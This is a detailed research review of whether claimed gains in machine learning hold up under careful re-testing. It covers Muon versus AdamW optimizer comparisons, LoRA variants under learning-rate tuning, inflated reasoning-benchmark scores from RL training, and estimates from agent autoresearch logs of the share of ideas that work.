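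They also fitted formulas for the final loss and concluded that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is weak because the formulas give nearly equal losses with 140 billion tokens, about 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The difference is smaller than either formula's typical error on the runs used to fit it.

### Why rankings change during training

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. While the rate is high, random differences between batches push the parameters around and keep the loss higher than it would otherwise be. Lowering the rate lets the parameters settle, and the loss drops. Some optimizers and settings gain more from this than others, so their ranking halfway through a run may differ from their ranking at the end.

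Weight decay alone can have this effect. In one of their tests, changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but then level off. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In many layers of a modern Transformer, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant barely changes the model's output, because a later step rescales the result. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction. Weight decay keeps the matrix small, and an update of a given size turns a small matrix further than a large one, so changing the weight decay is much like changing the learning rate.

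Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only finished runs, each with a learning-rate schedule planned for its own length. Stopping every run early at the same point takes less compute, but the method that leads then may not lead at the end of a full run. Kaddour and colleagues also saw rankings reverse as the learning rate fell.

### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi made a similar comparison at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), training 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU hours. MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, performed best on the 720-million-parameter models. Both beat the matrix-based methods, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that Muon, a matrix-based method, was clearly better than MARS.

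Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers designed to average out the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, so they also reduce that advantage.

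This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, reaching second place at 262,000 tokens per batch. They trained the 720-million-parameter models, on which MARS did so well, with batches of a million tokens, so small batches cannot explain that result.

Tuning is a more plausible cause there. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates between 0.001 and 0.002, based on what they had learned from smaller models. Wen and colleagues searched at 520 million parameters and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. They also improved Muon's results by tuning a separate learning rate for the layers that Muon leaves to AdamW. The two benchmarks still do not settle whether Muon beats AdEMAMix, because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix.

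The best optimizer depended on training length in both studies. Semenov and colleagues found that, with the smallest models and batches, a version of Muon was best after a billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix was best and AdamW nearly matched Muon. Wen and colleagues found Muon best at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio and Soap or Kron better at eight times. An optimizer chosen from short runs may therefore be the wrong choice for commercial models, which developers often train far beyond that ratio.

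### Does Muon's advantage last in larger models?

Muon, which first attracted attention in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has held up better in these re-tests than most of its rivals. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, and the developers of DeepSeek-V4 have also adopted Muon. These cases show that Muon works at very large scale, but measuring how much compute it saves would take a matching run with AdamW.

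Tests above 1.2 billion parameters suggest that Muon still helps, but their results differ on whether its advantage shrinks. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the decline that Wen and colleagues reported. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times faster than AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues kept the same settings for larger models, the speedup quickly disappeared.

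Small tuning errors can have such large effects because the loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute, a small change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L. For language models, α can be as low as 0.05, so a loss 2 per cent too high looks like a difference of about 40 per cent in compute.

Weight decay may explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues found that it should shrink as a model's layers get wider, and that keeping it constant works well for AdamW but can be far from the best choice for Muon. Wen and colleagues had assumed that Muon's weight decay did not need retuning at larger sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Muon may therefore have been under-tuned in the runs where its advantage seemed to fade.

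The follow-up by Wen, Dang and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was about 10 per cent faster than AdamW. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster, and its gain grew with longer training. But Hyperball also improves Adam, so not all of the gain comes from Muon. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The researchers chose both runs' settings by hand, so this was not a comparison under equal tuning.

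*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-tested a new version of Muon that changes how weight decay works, and found that comparisons with a fixed product of learning rate and weight decay overstated its gain roughly tenfold. Tuning that product in ordinary Muon gave almost all of the benefit. The remaining gain grew with model size, but the largest model tested had only 15 million active parameters, so this trend is weak evidence about models of practical size.

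Other measurements disagree on whether Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks with scale. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that Muon beat AdamW by less as the models grew. They used small batches of about 65,000 tokens, which probably held Muon back. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. The loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both optimizers, which implies that Muon's advantage was steady over the range tested.

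The largest language-model comparison comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, with 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both. It also continued to work well with batches of 50 or 75 million tokens, two and three times the normal size. Larger batches let more processors share the work, which can shorten a run that uses the same number of tokens.

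This is good evidence that Muon still helps in large models, but it does not reliably show how large the speedup is. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate so that its updates were about as large as AdamW's, instead of tuning the rate separately for each optimizer. Qiu and colleagues consider this shortcut wrong for models of different widths. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, the Muon run also used twice the batch size of the AdamW run and, unlike that run, increased the batch size gradually. On that model's benchmarks, Muon's average was higher in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

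Some of Muon's advantage disappears when researchers compare optimizers at equal training time instead of equal tokens. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. It reports a lower loss for Muon after equal numbers of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small language models. Muon did better with equal data, but AdamW did better with equal time because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. That share depends heavily on the software and should be much lower in a well-engineered large run. The same tests showed that Muon was more sensitive to poor settings. With a single setting picked at random, its expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for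 AdamW.

A model with a lower pretraining loss may also not be better after fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training for particular uses that usually follows pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If this holds for commercial models, a comparison that ends with pretraining could favour the wrong optimizer even when both were tuned equally.

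## Do recent fine-tuning and reasoning methods for language models keep their gains?

Most researchers who proposed new fine-tuning methods did not tune the old one, even though fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, which should make careful comparisons easier. Two large re-tests from early 2026 found that plain LoRA, the standard way to fine-tune a language model with little compute, matches nearly all of its proposed successors once each method has a suitable learning rate. The claimed gains from training models to reason have shrunk too, but mostly because the original scores were unreliable.

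### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by an m × n matrix W, LoRA computes

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here B is an m × r matrix, A is r × n, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is much smaller than m and n. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, while W has 16.8 million. After training, the developer can add the correction to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

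A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Training also begins slowly, because the gradient for A is proportional to B and A therefore does not move on the first step. Many variants change the starting values. PiSSA takes them from the strongest directions in W, and LoRA-GA takes them from the gradient of the full matrix, which makes its first gradients about 100 times larger than LoRA's. Other variants change the structure or the updates. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately, and LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A.

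These changes can shift the best learning rate. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. With η = 1/λ, one step reaches the minimum, and with η above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. In a model with many parameters, the direction with the greatest curvature limits the learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured that curvature at the start of fine-tuning for a 600-million-parameter model. PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. LoRA-GA's curvature was up to 100 times higher than LoRA's, but its best rate was only 18 times lower. Initial curvature therefore predicts the direction of the shift and roughly its size. It is little help in predicting the best rate for DoRA, which has the same starting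 point as LoRA.

### LoRA against its variants

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a badly chosen learning rate can exaggerate a gain. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At a learning rate of 1e-6 (one millionth), LoRA-GA scored 64.06 per cent and plain LoRA 52.82. A paper that tested only this rate could have reported an improvement of 11 points. At 5e-5, the lead fell to 1.89 points, with LoRA-GA at 72.02 and plain LoRA at 70.13. At 1e-4, plain LoRA reached 75.51, while the best score by any variant at any learning rate was 75.59, from LoRA+. With each method at its best learning rate, LoRA-GA could therefore lead plain LoRA by at most 0.08 points, which is one of GSM8K's 1,319 questions.

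LoRA-GA did outperform plain LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-6, because plain LoRA barely changes the model at that rate and larger initial gradients help. But raising plain LoRA's learning rate solves the same problem without a new method.

The full study covered 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments, including language-understanding tasks, code generation and image classification. Plain LoRA matched or beat most variants in all these areas. The clearest exception was RaSA, which shares part of its matrices across layers to get a higher rank from the same number of parameters. It averaged 81.37 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 79.66 for LoRA. RaSA and the variant RandLoRA also did slightly better than LoRA on code. However, in a timing test RaSA took a third longer to train than LoRA, and even a less demanding version of RandLoRA took nearly three times as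 long, so these small gains might disappear if the methods were compared at equal compute.

A shared learning rate can also be unfair to the new method. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the variant HiRA scored 16.6 points below LoRA on GLUE because it learns slowly at low rates. He et al. found that several variants needed rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA's, which most of the original papers had not mentioned.

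They used a single random seed and, in the main experiments, tuned only the learning rate. Lee and colleagues fill some of these gaps. They first checked 64 papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared LoRA with nine variants, using models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and four kinds of task. They tried up to 16 learning rates, and also varied the batch size and rank for some combinations of model and task. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, averaged over three runs at rank 128 and batch size 64.

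| Learning rate | LoRA, accuracy (%) | PiSSA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 2e-4 | 17.54 | 20.68 (its best) |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.46 (its best) | 19.11 |
| 2e-3 | 13.33 | 9.57 |

PiSSA wins by 4.6 points or loses by 3.8, depending on the learning rate. The two best scores differ by 0.22, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of nearly 0.8. All ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics with the 600-million-parameter model. Lee and colleagues tested only four of the variants on the larger Llama models, where the gaps reached 1.75 points on code and 1.81 on mathematics.

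Some of the remaining differences may be genuine. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led by 0.33 at rank 256, while MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions in W, showed the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues also point out that LoRA-One, which they did not test, had reported a gain of about 2 per cent over LoRA even with a thorough learning-rate search. A variant can also be worth using for reasons other than accuracy, for example if it helps the model forget less of what it learned in pretraining. But the two re-tests rule out, at least up to 13 billion parameters, the large general improvements that some inventors reported for the tested variants.

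### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that GRPO, the usual algorithm, compares the answers to a problem by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

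Researchers often measured the results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Language models pick their words partly at random, and Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing only the random seed moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, could also move them by up to 15. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Switching to another evaluation program lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. Leaving out the prompt format a model had been trained with, or cutting off its long answers, also lowered scores.

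They then re-ran published models on the same hardware and software, with good sampling settings for each model and ten seeds for the small tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar check in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging scores over 32 answers per problem. The table compares the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and four models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning.

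| Model | AIME 2024, originally reported (%) | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 48.1 | – | 45.6 |

Open-RS3's gain disappeared in both checks. STILL-3 scored 6 points higher than the starting model in one check but only 0.3 higher in the other, which used more samples. DeepScaleR's gain shrank but did not disappear, at 7 to 8 points on the 2024 problems and 6 to 8 on the 2025 problems. Nemotron, which NVIDIA trained for unusually long, kept a lead of more than 14 points. Re-running DAPO-Qwen-32B, a larger model, raised its score from a reported 50.0 to 51.6.

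Giving the trained model more tries than the original can also create an apparent gain. Some papers report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. Comparing the trained model's pass@8 with the original's pass@1 would therefore show a large improvement even if training had done nothing. Tu and colleagues cite experiments in which the original models narrowed or closed the gap when they got as many tries as the trained ones. In those cases, training had mostly made the model more likely to give an answer on its first try that it could already produce. That is useful to someone who wants one answer, but it is a smaller achievement than solving new kinds of problem.

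Contamination means that test problems were already in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues tested for it by giving models the beginning of a problem and asking them to continue. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest word for word for 40 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the AIME 2025 ones. The two exams have the same format, so memorisation is the most likely explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, without seeing the last fifth of the question, compared with 2.8 per cent for a Llama model.

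This makes some of the gains that seem solid harder to interpret. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500, far more than chance could explain. The same training raised its AIME 2025 score only from 8.7 to 8.8 per cent. AIME problems are much harder, which may explain part of the difference, but some of the gain on MATH-500 could be better recall. The gain from Open Reasoner Zero is more convincing. It raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 15.7 per cent on AIME 2025, about twice the 7.3 per cent of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

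Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions kept its gains better than most of the reinforcement learning methods did. OpenThinker, trained this way from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, scored 26.0 on AIME 2025. The solutions came from a stronger model, though, so this method depends on already having a better reasoning model.

Accuracy can also rise because a model answers questions it would previously have declined. On a factual quiz, Tu and colleagues counted 2,492 unanswered questions for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4 per cent for the ordinary model and 17.1 per cent for the trained version. Supervised training on reasoning had nearly the same effect, so the problem isn't specific to RLVR.

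### Tuning artefacts and evaluation artefacts

The LoRA gains and the Open-RS3 gain vanished for different reasons. The LoRA gains were a tuning artefact, because the scores were accurate but the baseline was badly trained. Plain LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-6 does score about 53 per cent on GSM8K, so finding the problem requires retraining the model with better settings, not testing it more carefully. The Open-RS3 gain was an evaluation artefact, because the score fell from 46.7 to about 30 while the model's weights stayed the same. Anyone with the published weights can find an evaluation artefact without training anything.

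A gain that holds up under careful evaluation is therefore weaker evidence for a training method than one that holds up under equal tuning. The re-runs show that DeepScaleR is better at mathematics than the model it started from, but not that its training method is better than competing methods, because neither group retrained the competing models with the same data, compute and tuning budget.

Later RLVR papers vary in how carefully they handle tuning. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several versions of GRPO at one shared learning rate of 1e-6, which the LoRA results show is risky. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) more strictly compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own answers that the checker accepts. Both methods use the same prompts, equal numbers of sampled answers and three seeds. The baseline is also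 tuned with a search of 27 training runs, while GRPO uses a single recipe, so a win for GRPO would be stronger evidence than a win for the baseline.

Measured gains can also vary with the training seed. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its new method beat GRPO by 2.0, 7.1 and 5.2 points in three paired runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. The paper describes the gain as consistent in direction but not established (p = 0.083), which is reasonable for three runs. On a second model, with five seeds, the average gain was 6.6 points and the evidence was stronger. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and no independent test has confirmed the results yet, whereas the two LoRA studies support each other.

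Tu and colleagues argue that RLVR still works where a program can check the answers, and that only the size and meaning of the gains are in doubt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) fits that view. It reports nine GRPO runs, three seeds for each of three reward rules, that trained models to answer questions by searching. The untrained model gave exactly the right answer 9.2 per cent of the time, and every trained model reached at least 24.9 per cent after at most 180 steps. The two best reward rules averaged 30.7 and 30.5 per cent. That difference is far smaller than the spread between seeds, and their order reversed when two of the three seeds trained for longer.

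## What share of machine learning ideas work?

Re-tests start from ideas already published as improvements. The base rate covers every idea researchers try, including those they drop after one bad run. Estimates of it vary widely because people use different denominators. Suppose a group thinks of 200 changes, runs 50 and publishes 5, and 2 of the 5 hold up in a careful re-test. If none of the group's other ideas would have worked, the success rate is 1 per cent of ideas imagined, 4 per cent of ideas run and 40 per cent of ideas published. Among methods that other researchers adopt, it may be close to 100 per cent.

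The bar for success matters as much, for example whether a gain must exceed the noise or carry over to a larger model.

### Published ideas

The standard count of published ideas that work comes from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google. They rebuilt many proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase. They pretrained each variant on web text, measured its loss on held-out text and fine-tuned it on three language tasks. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German. The baseline model had 223 million parameters.

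The results cover 51 variants, of which 15 (29 per cent) finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Eight of those 15 had more parameters than the baseline. The other seven (14 per cent of all variants) beat it with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. Five of the seven are versions of a single idea, the gated linear unit, which multiplies together two different transformations of a layer's input. Another is RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the model's internal signals. The last replaced 12 layers with 18 narrower ones, and its loss was only 0.007 lower than the baseline's, which is hardly more than the variation between seeds. Counting ideas instead of variants leaves two clear successes, gated linear units and RMSNorm.

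But requiring equal parameter counts is sometimes too strict. Two of the eight larger winners were mixture-of-experts designs, which had three to five times as many parameters but needed only about 5 per cent more computation. Developers now use such designs in many large models.

Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase they were using. They concluded that improvements often fail to carry over from one implementation to another. To check for mistakes in their own implementations, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new implementation was correct.

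Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed at settings from T5, a model much like their baseline, so the comparison was not made under equal tuning. They argued that a useful change should work without retuning, but the LoRA and optimizer re-tests showed that the best learning rate can move far when a method changes. They did tune one variant, the Universal Transformer, and trying 25 configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265. That was still worse than the baseline's 2.182, but the improvement was larger than any winning variant's lead over the baseline. The 14 and 29 per cent are therefore the shares of published ideas that work without retuning, and the shares might be higher with tuning.

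Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline now included SwiGLU, one of the gated units that had succeeded in 2021. Ideas that work thus make it harder for later ones to show a gain. They trained the baseline three times to measure the noise and scored each model on 12 benchmarks. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. With 19 tests, however, a few are likely to look good by chance, and only two modifications still passed after they corrected for this. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

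That leaves one success in 19, an attention rule called Softpick, which raised the average score by 0.9 points. Comparing three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which doesn't meet the corrected significance threshold of about 0.0026. But Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the modifications, so some that failed might have done better with another learning rate.

### Ideas that agents ran

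Human researchers rarely publish a list of everything they tried. Public leaderboards such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, list only the records. In an autoresearch loop, a language model proposes a change, runs the training and keeps the change if the score improves. The loop can log every attempt.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released the best-known program of this kind in March 2026. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training, a success rate of about 3 per cent. According to the newsletter Latent Space, which relayed Karpathy's post, the agent worked on a 12-layer model and the changes carried over to a 24-layer model. On the larger model, they cut the time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.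 Each change therefore saved about 0.6 per cent of the training time on average, because (1.80/2.02)^(1/20) ≈ 0.994. The reported time is for all 20 together, so it does not show that each of them helped.

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports 29 kept improvements from 276 experiments in a run on the full version of Karpathy's training code. It is unclear whether this was an early stage of the 700-experiment run. If it was, at least nine of the 29 did not make it into the final 20.

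Many of the 20 changes adjusted existing settings, such as the constants for AdamW's running averages and the parameters' starting values, and were not new ideas in the usual sense. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that without more specific instructions, the program defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". In a second round, he told it to look for ideas in a public project on fast training. It then added some new architectural components, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. A kept change that only adjusts existing settings does make training faster, but it shows that the baseline was under-tuned, not that a new idea beats a well-tuned baseline.

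In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) used a team of nine agents that criticise one another's proposals before running them. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on a single processor. Starting from a program that had already been through 50 experiments, the team accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments. A single agent running Karpathy's loop from the same program found none in 100. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program's noise, and three others changed the value of an existing setting, such as the final learning rate. The team's acceptance rate of 7.5 per cent counts only proposals that survived discussion, so the rate for all the agents' ideas must be lower.

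*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of failures. Agents made 1,197 attempts to improve three training programs, two for small language models and one for an image classifier. They kept 45 changes, and another 592 ran properly but did not improve the score. The remaining 560 crashed, broke a limit on time or size, or missed a required accuracy. The success rate is 4 per cent of all attempts, or 7 per cent if those 560 are excluded. The second figure may be a better measure of the ideas, since a crash often shows only that the agent wrote bad code.

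The rate also depended on how far the program had already improved and what the agents knew. On one of the language-model tasks, they kept 16 of the first 200 changes but 20 of the next 700. *Rehearse* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 70 to 43 per cent, in research logs from a system called AutoSOTA. Agents that could not see the results of earlier attempts kept only 3 of 200 changes.

That language-model task comes from a public contest with a stricter standard for success. To claim a record, an entrant must beat the old one by about 0.0072 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and OpenAI requires enough repeated runs to show the gain at p < 0.01. The 36 changes that the agents kept on this task improved the score by 0.0088 in total, so they amount to at most one success in 900 attempts by the contest's standard.

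| Source | Ideas counted | What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 variants of mostly published changes | Lower final loss | 15 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues | The same 51 | Lower loss with equal parameters and calculation | 7 | 14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 published changes | More than two standard deviations better | 6 | 32% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same 19 | Better after correcting for 19 tests | 2 | 11% |
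| Zhao and colleagues | The same 19 | Also trains stably at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 5% |
| Karpathy, in Kahn | About 700 changes run by an agent | In the final set that sped up a larger model | About 20 | 3% |
| Karpathy, in Garry's List | 276 changes run by an agent | Kept by the loop | 29 | 11% |
| Gao and colleagues, agent team | 93 experiments | Accepted, with a second seed in close cases | 7 | 8% |
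| Gao and colleagues, single agent | 100 experiments | Accepted | 0 | 0% |
| Ning and colleagues | 1,197 attempts | Kept by the loop | 45 | 4% |
| Ning and colleagues | 637 valid attempts | Kept by the loop | 45 | 7% |

Novel ideas seem to do worse than these rates suggest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the company's own experiment, in which two coding agents made about 10,000 runs, trying to reach a target loss in fewer steps by changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents got down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning published methods. In a separate phase, they had to check that each idea was new before trying it, and none of the new ideas improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect suspects that some good ideas failed unfairly, because the agents did not always retune the learning rate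 for a new optimizer and sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling.

### How many apparent successes are real?

Suppose that a share p of the ideas tried are good. A good idea passes its experiment with probability s, and a bad one passes with probability f, through luck or a flaw in the comparison. The good ideas that pass make up ps of the total and the bad ones that pass make up (1 − p)f, so the share of apparent successes that are real is

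ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 3 per cent of 1,000 ideas are good, and an experiment passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of bad ones, then 24 of the 30 good ideas pass, along with about 48 of the 970 bad ones. Only a third of the ideas that pass are good, even though the experiment rejects 95 per cent of bad ideas.

Reducing f, the share of bad ideas that pass, helps much more than raising s, the share of good ideas that pass. If every good idea passed, the share of passing ideas that are good would rise only from 33 to 38 per cent, but cutting f to 1 per cent would raise it to 71. The easiest way to cut f is to repeat the experiment. If an idea must pass two independent tests of the same quality, f falls to 0.25 per cent and the share of passing ideas that are good rises to 89 per cent, though only 19 of the 30 good ideas pass instead of 24. But repeating the run with a new seed only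 helps screen out bad ideas that passed by chance. If the baseline is under-tuned, a bad idea will pass the second time for the same reason as the first.

Short, noisy runs make f a serious problem for autoresearch loops. A loop that keeps a change when its score is the best so far would keep some changes even if all of them were useless. If each run's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the loop would keep the kth change with probability 1/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 scores so far, including the starting program's, is equally likely to be the highest. On average, the loop would keep about 4 changes in 93 trials and 6 in 700. Luck could therefore account for a fair part of the successes in the logs, although Gao and colleagues guarded against this by running a second seed when a gain was within the noise.

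Real loops differ from this model in two ways that have opposite effects on the pass rate. Many changes do harm, and these pass less often than useless ones. But after a large genuine improvement, the best score is no longer unusually lucky, so useless changes pass more easily again.

A lucky best score also causes good ideas to be rejected. After 30 useless trials, the best score will be about two standard deviations above the program's true average. A change that improves the average by one standard deviation then has less than a one in five chance of beating that score in a single run. This may partly explain why the single agent in the *AutoScientists* experiment found nothing in 100 attempts, since it started from the winner of an earlier search.

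There is some direct evidence of false successes. When Prime Intellect's agents removed components from their best program one at a time, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components were doing harm. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counts such errors in loops where agents improve themselves against a benchmark. In three of the runs, a rule that took the best candidate accepted 35 changes, and 6 of them were false improvements. So 83 per cent of the accepted changes were real, and the one-third in the example above does not hold for every loop. A much stricter rule accepted only two changes in the same three runs, both of them real. Over all 30 runs, the stricter rule gained 2.35 percentage points on average, against 7.04 for the first rule, so a rule strict enough to avoid every false success can produce a smaller overall gain.

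For published results, f can be far higher than 5 per cent. In the earlier example, where two methods were equally good but the new one had 20 trials and the old one had one, f was about 95 per cent. Good methods win about as often, so s is nearly equal to f. The formula then gives a real share close to p, which means the published win is almost no evidence that the method works.

### From these counts to a base rate

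Re-tests measure the share of published successes that are real, which is the result of the formula, not p. Calculating p from that share also requires s and f for the original experiments, which are unknown. Suppose 14 per cent of published improvements are real, as in the stricter count from Narang and colleagues, and s is 80 per cent. That same result is consistent with a base rate p of about 1 per cent if f was 5 per cent, 6 per cent if f was 30 per cent, and 11 per cent if f was 60 per cent. The ideas that researchers re-test are also not a random sample. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose theirs to cover several categories and required a published test on a model of at least 500 million parameters.

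Agent logs are more useful here because they include the failures. If a share p of changes are real improvements, and a loop keeps a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then the share it keeps overall is q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f)/(s − f). If s is 80 per cent, Karpathy's log, with 20 changes kept out of 700, implies that p is 3.6 per cent when f is zero and 1.1 per cent when f is 2 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the log from Ning and colleagues gives 4.7 and 2.3 per cent, and the agent team's log, with 7 changes kept out of 93, gives 9.4 and 7.1 per cent.

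A reasonable estimate is therefore that 1 to 10 per cent of the ideas people test work. This estimate rests mostly on small changes that agents made to small models, and many of those changes were tuning. The rate could be below 1 per cent for new methods tested against a well-tuned baseline, since every novel idea in Prime Intellect's runs failed. Experienced researchers may do better than the agents, but there is no comparable log of their attempts. To measure the rate directly, a laboratory would have to re-test a random sample of the ideas its researchers had tried, including the abandoned ones, with equal tuning.

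## Is the share low because good ideas are rare or because of research incentives?

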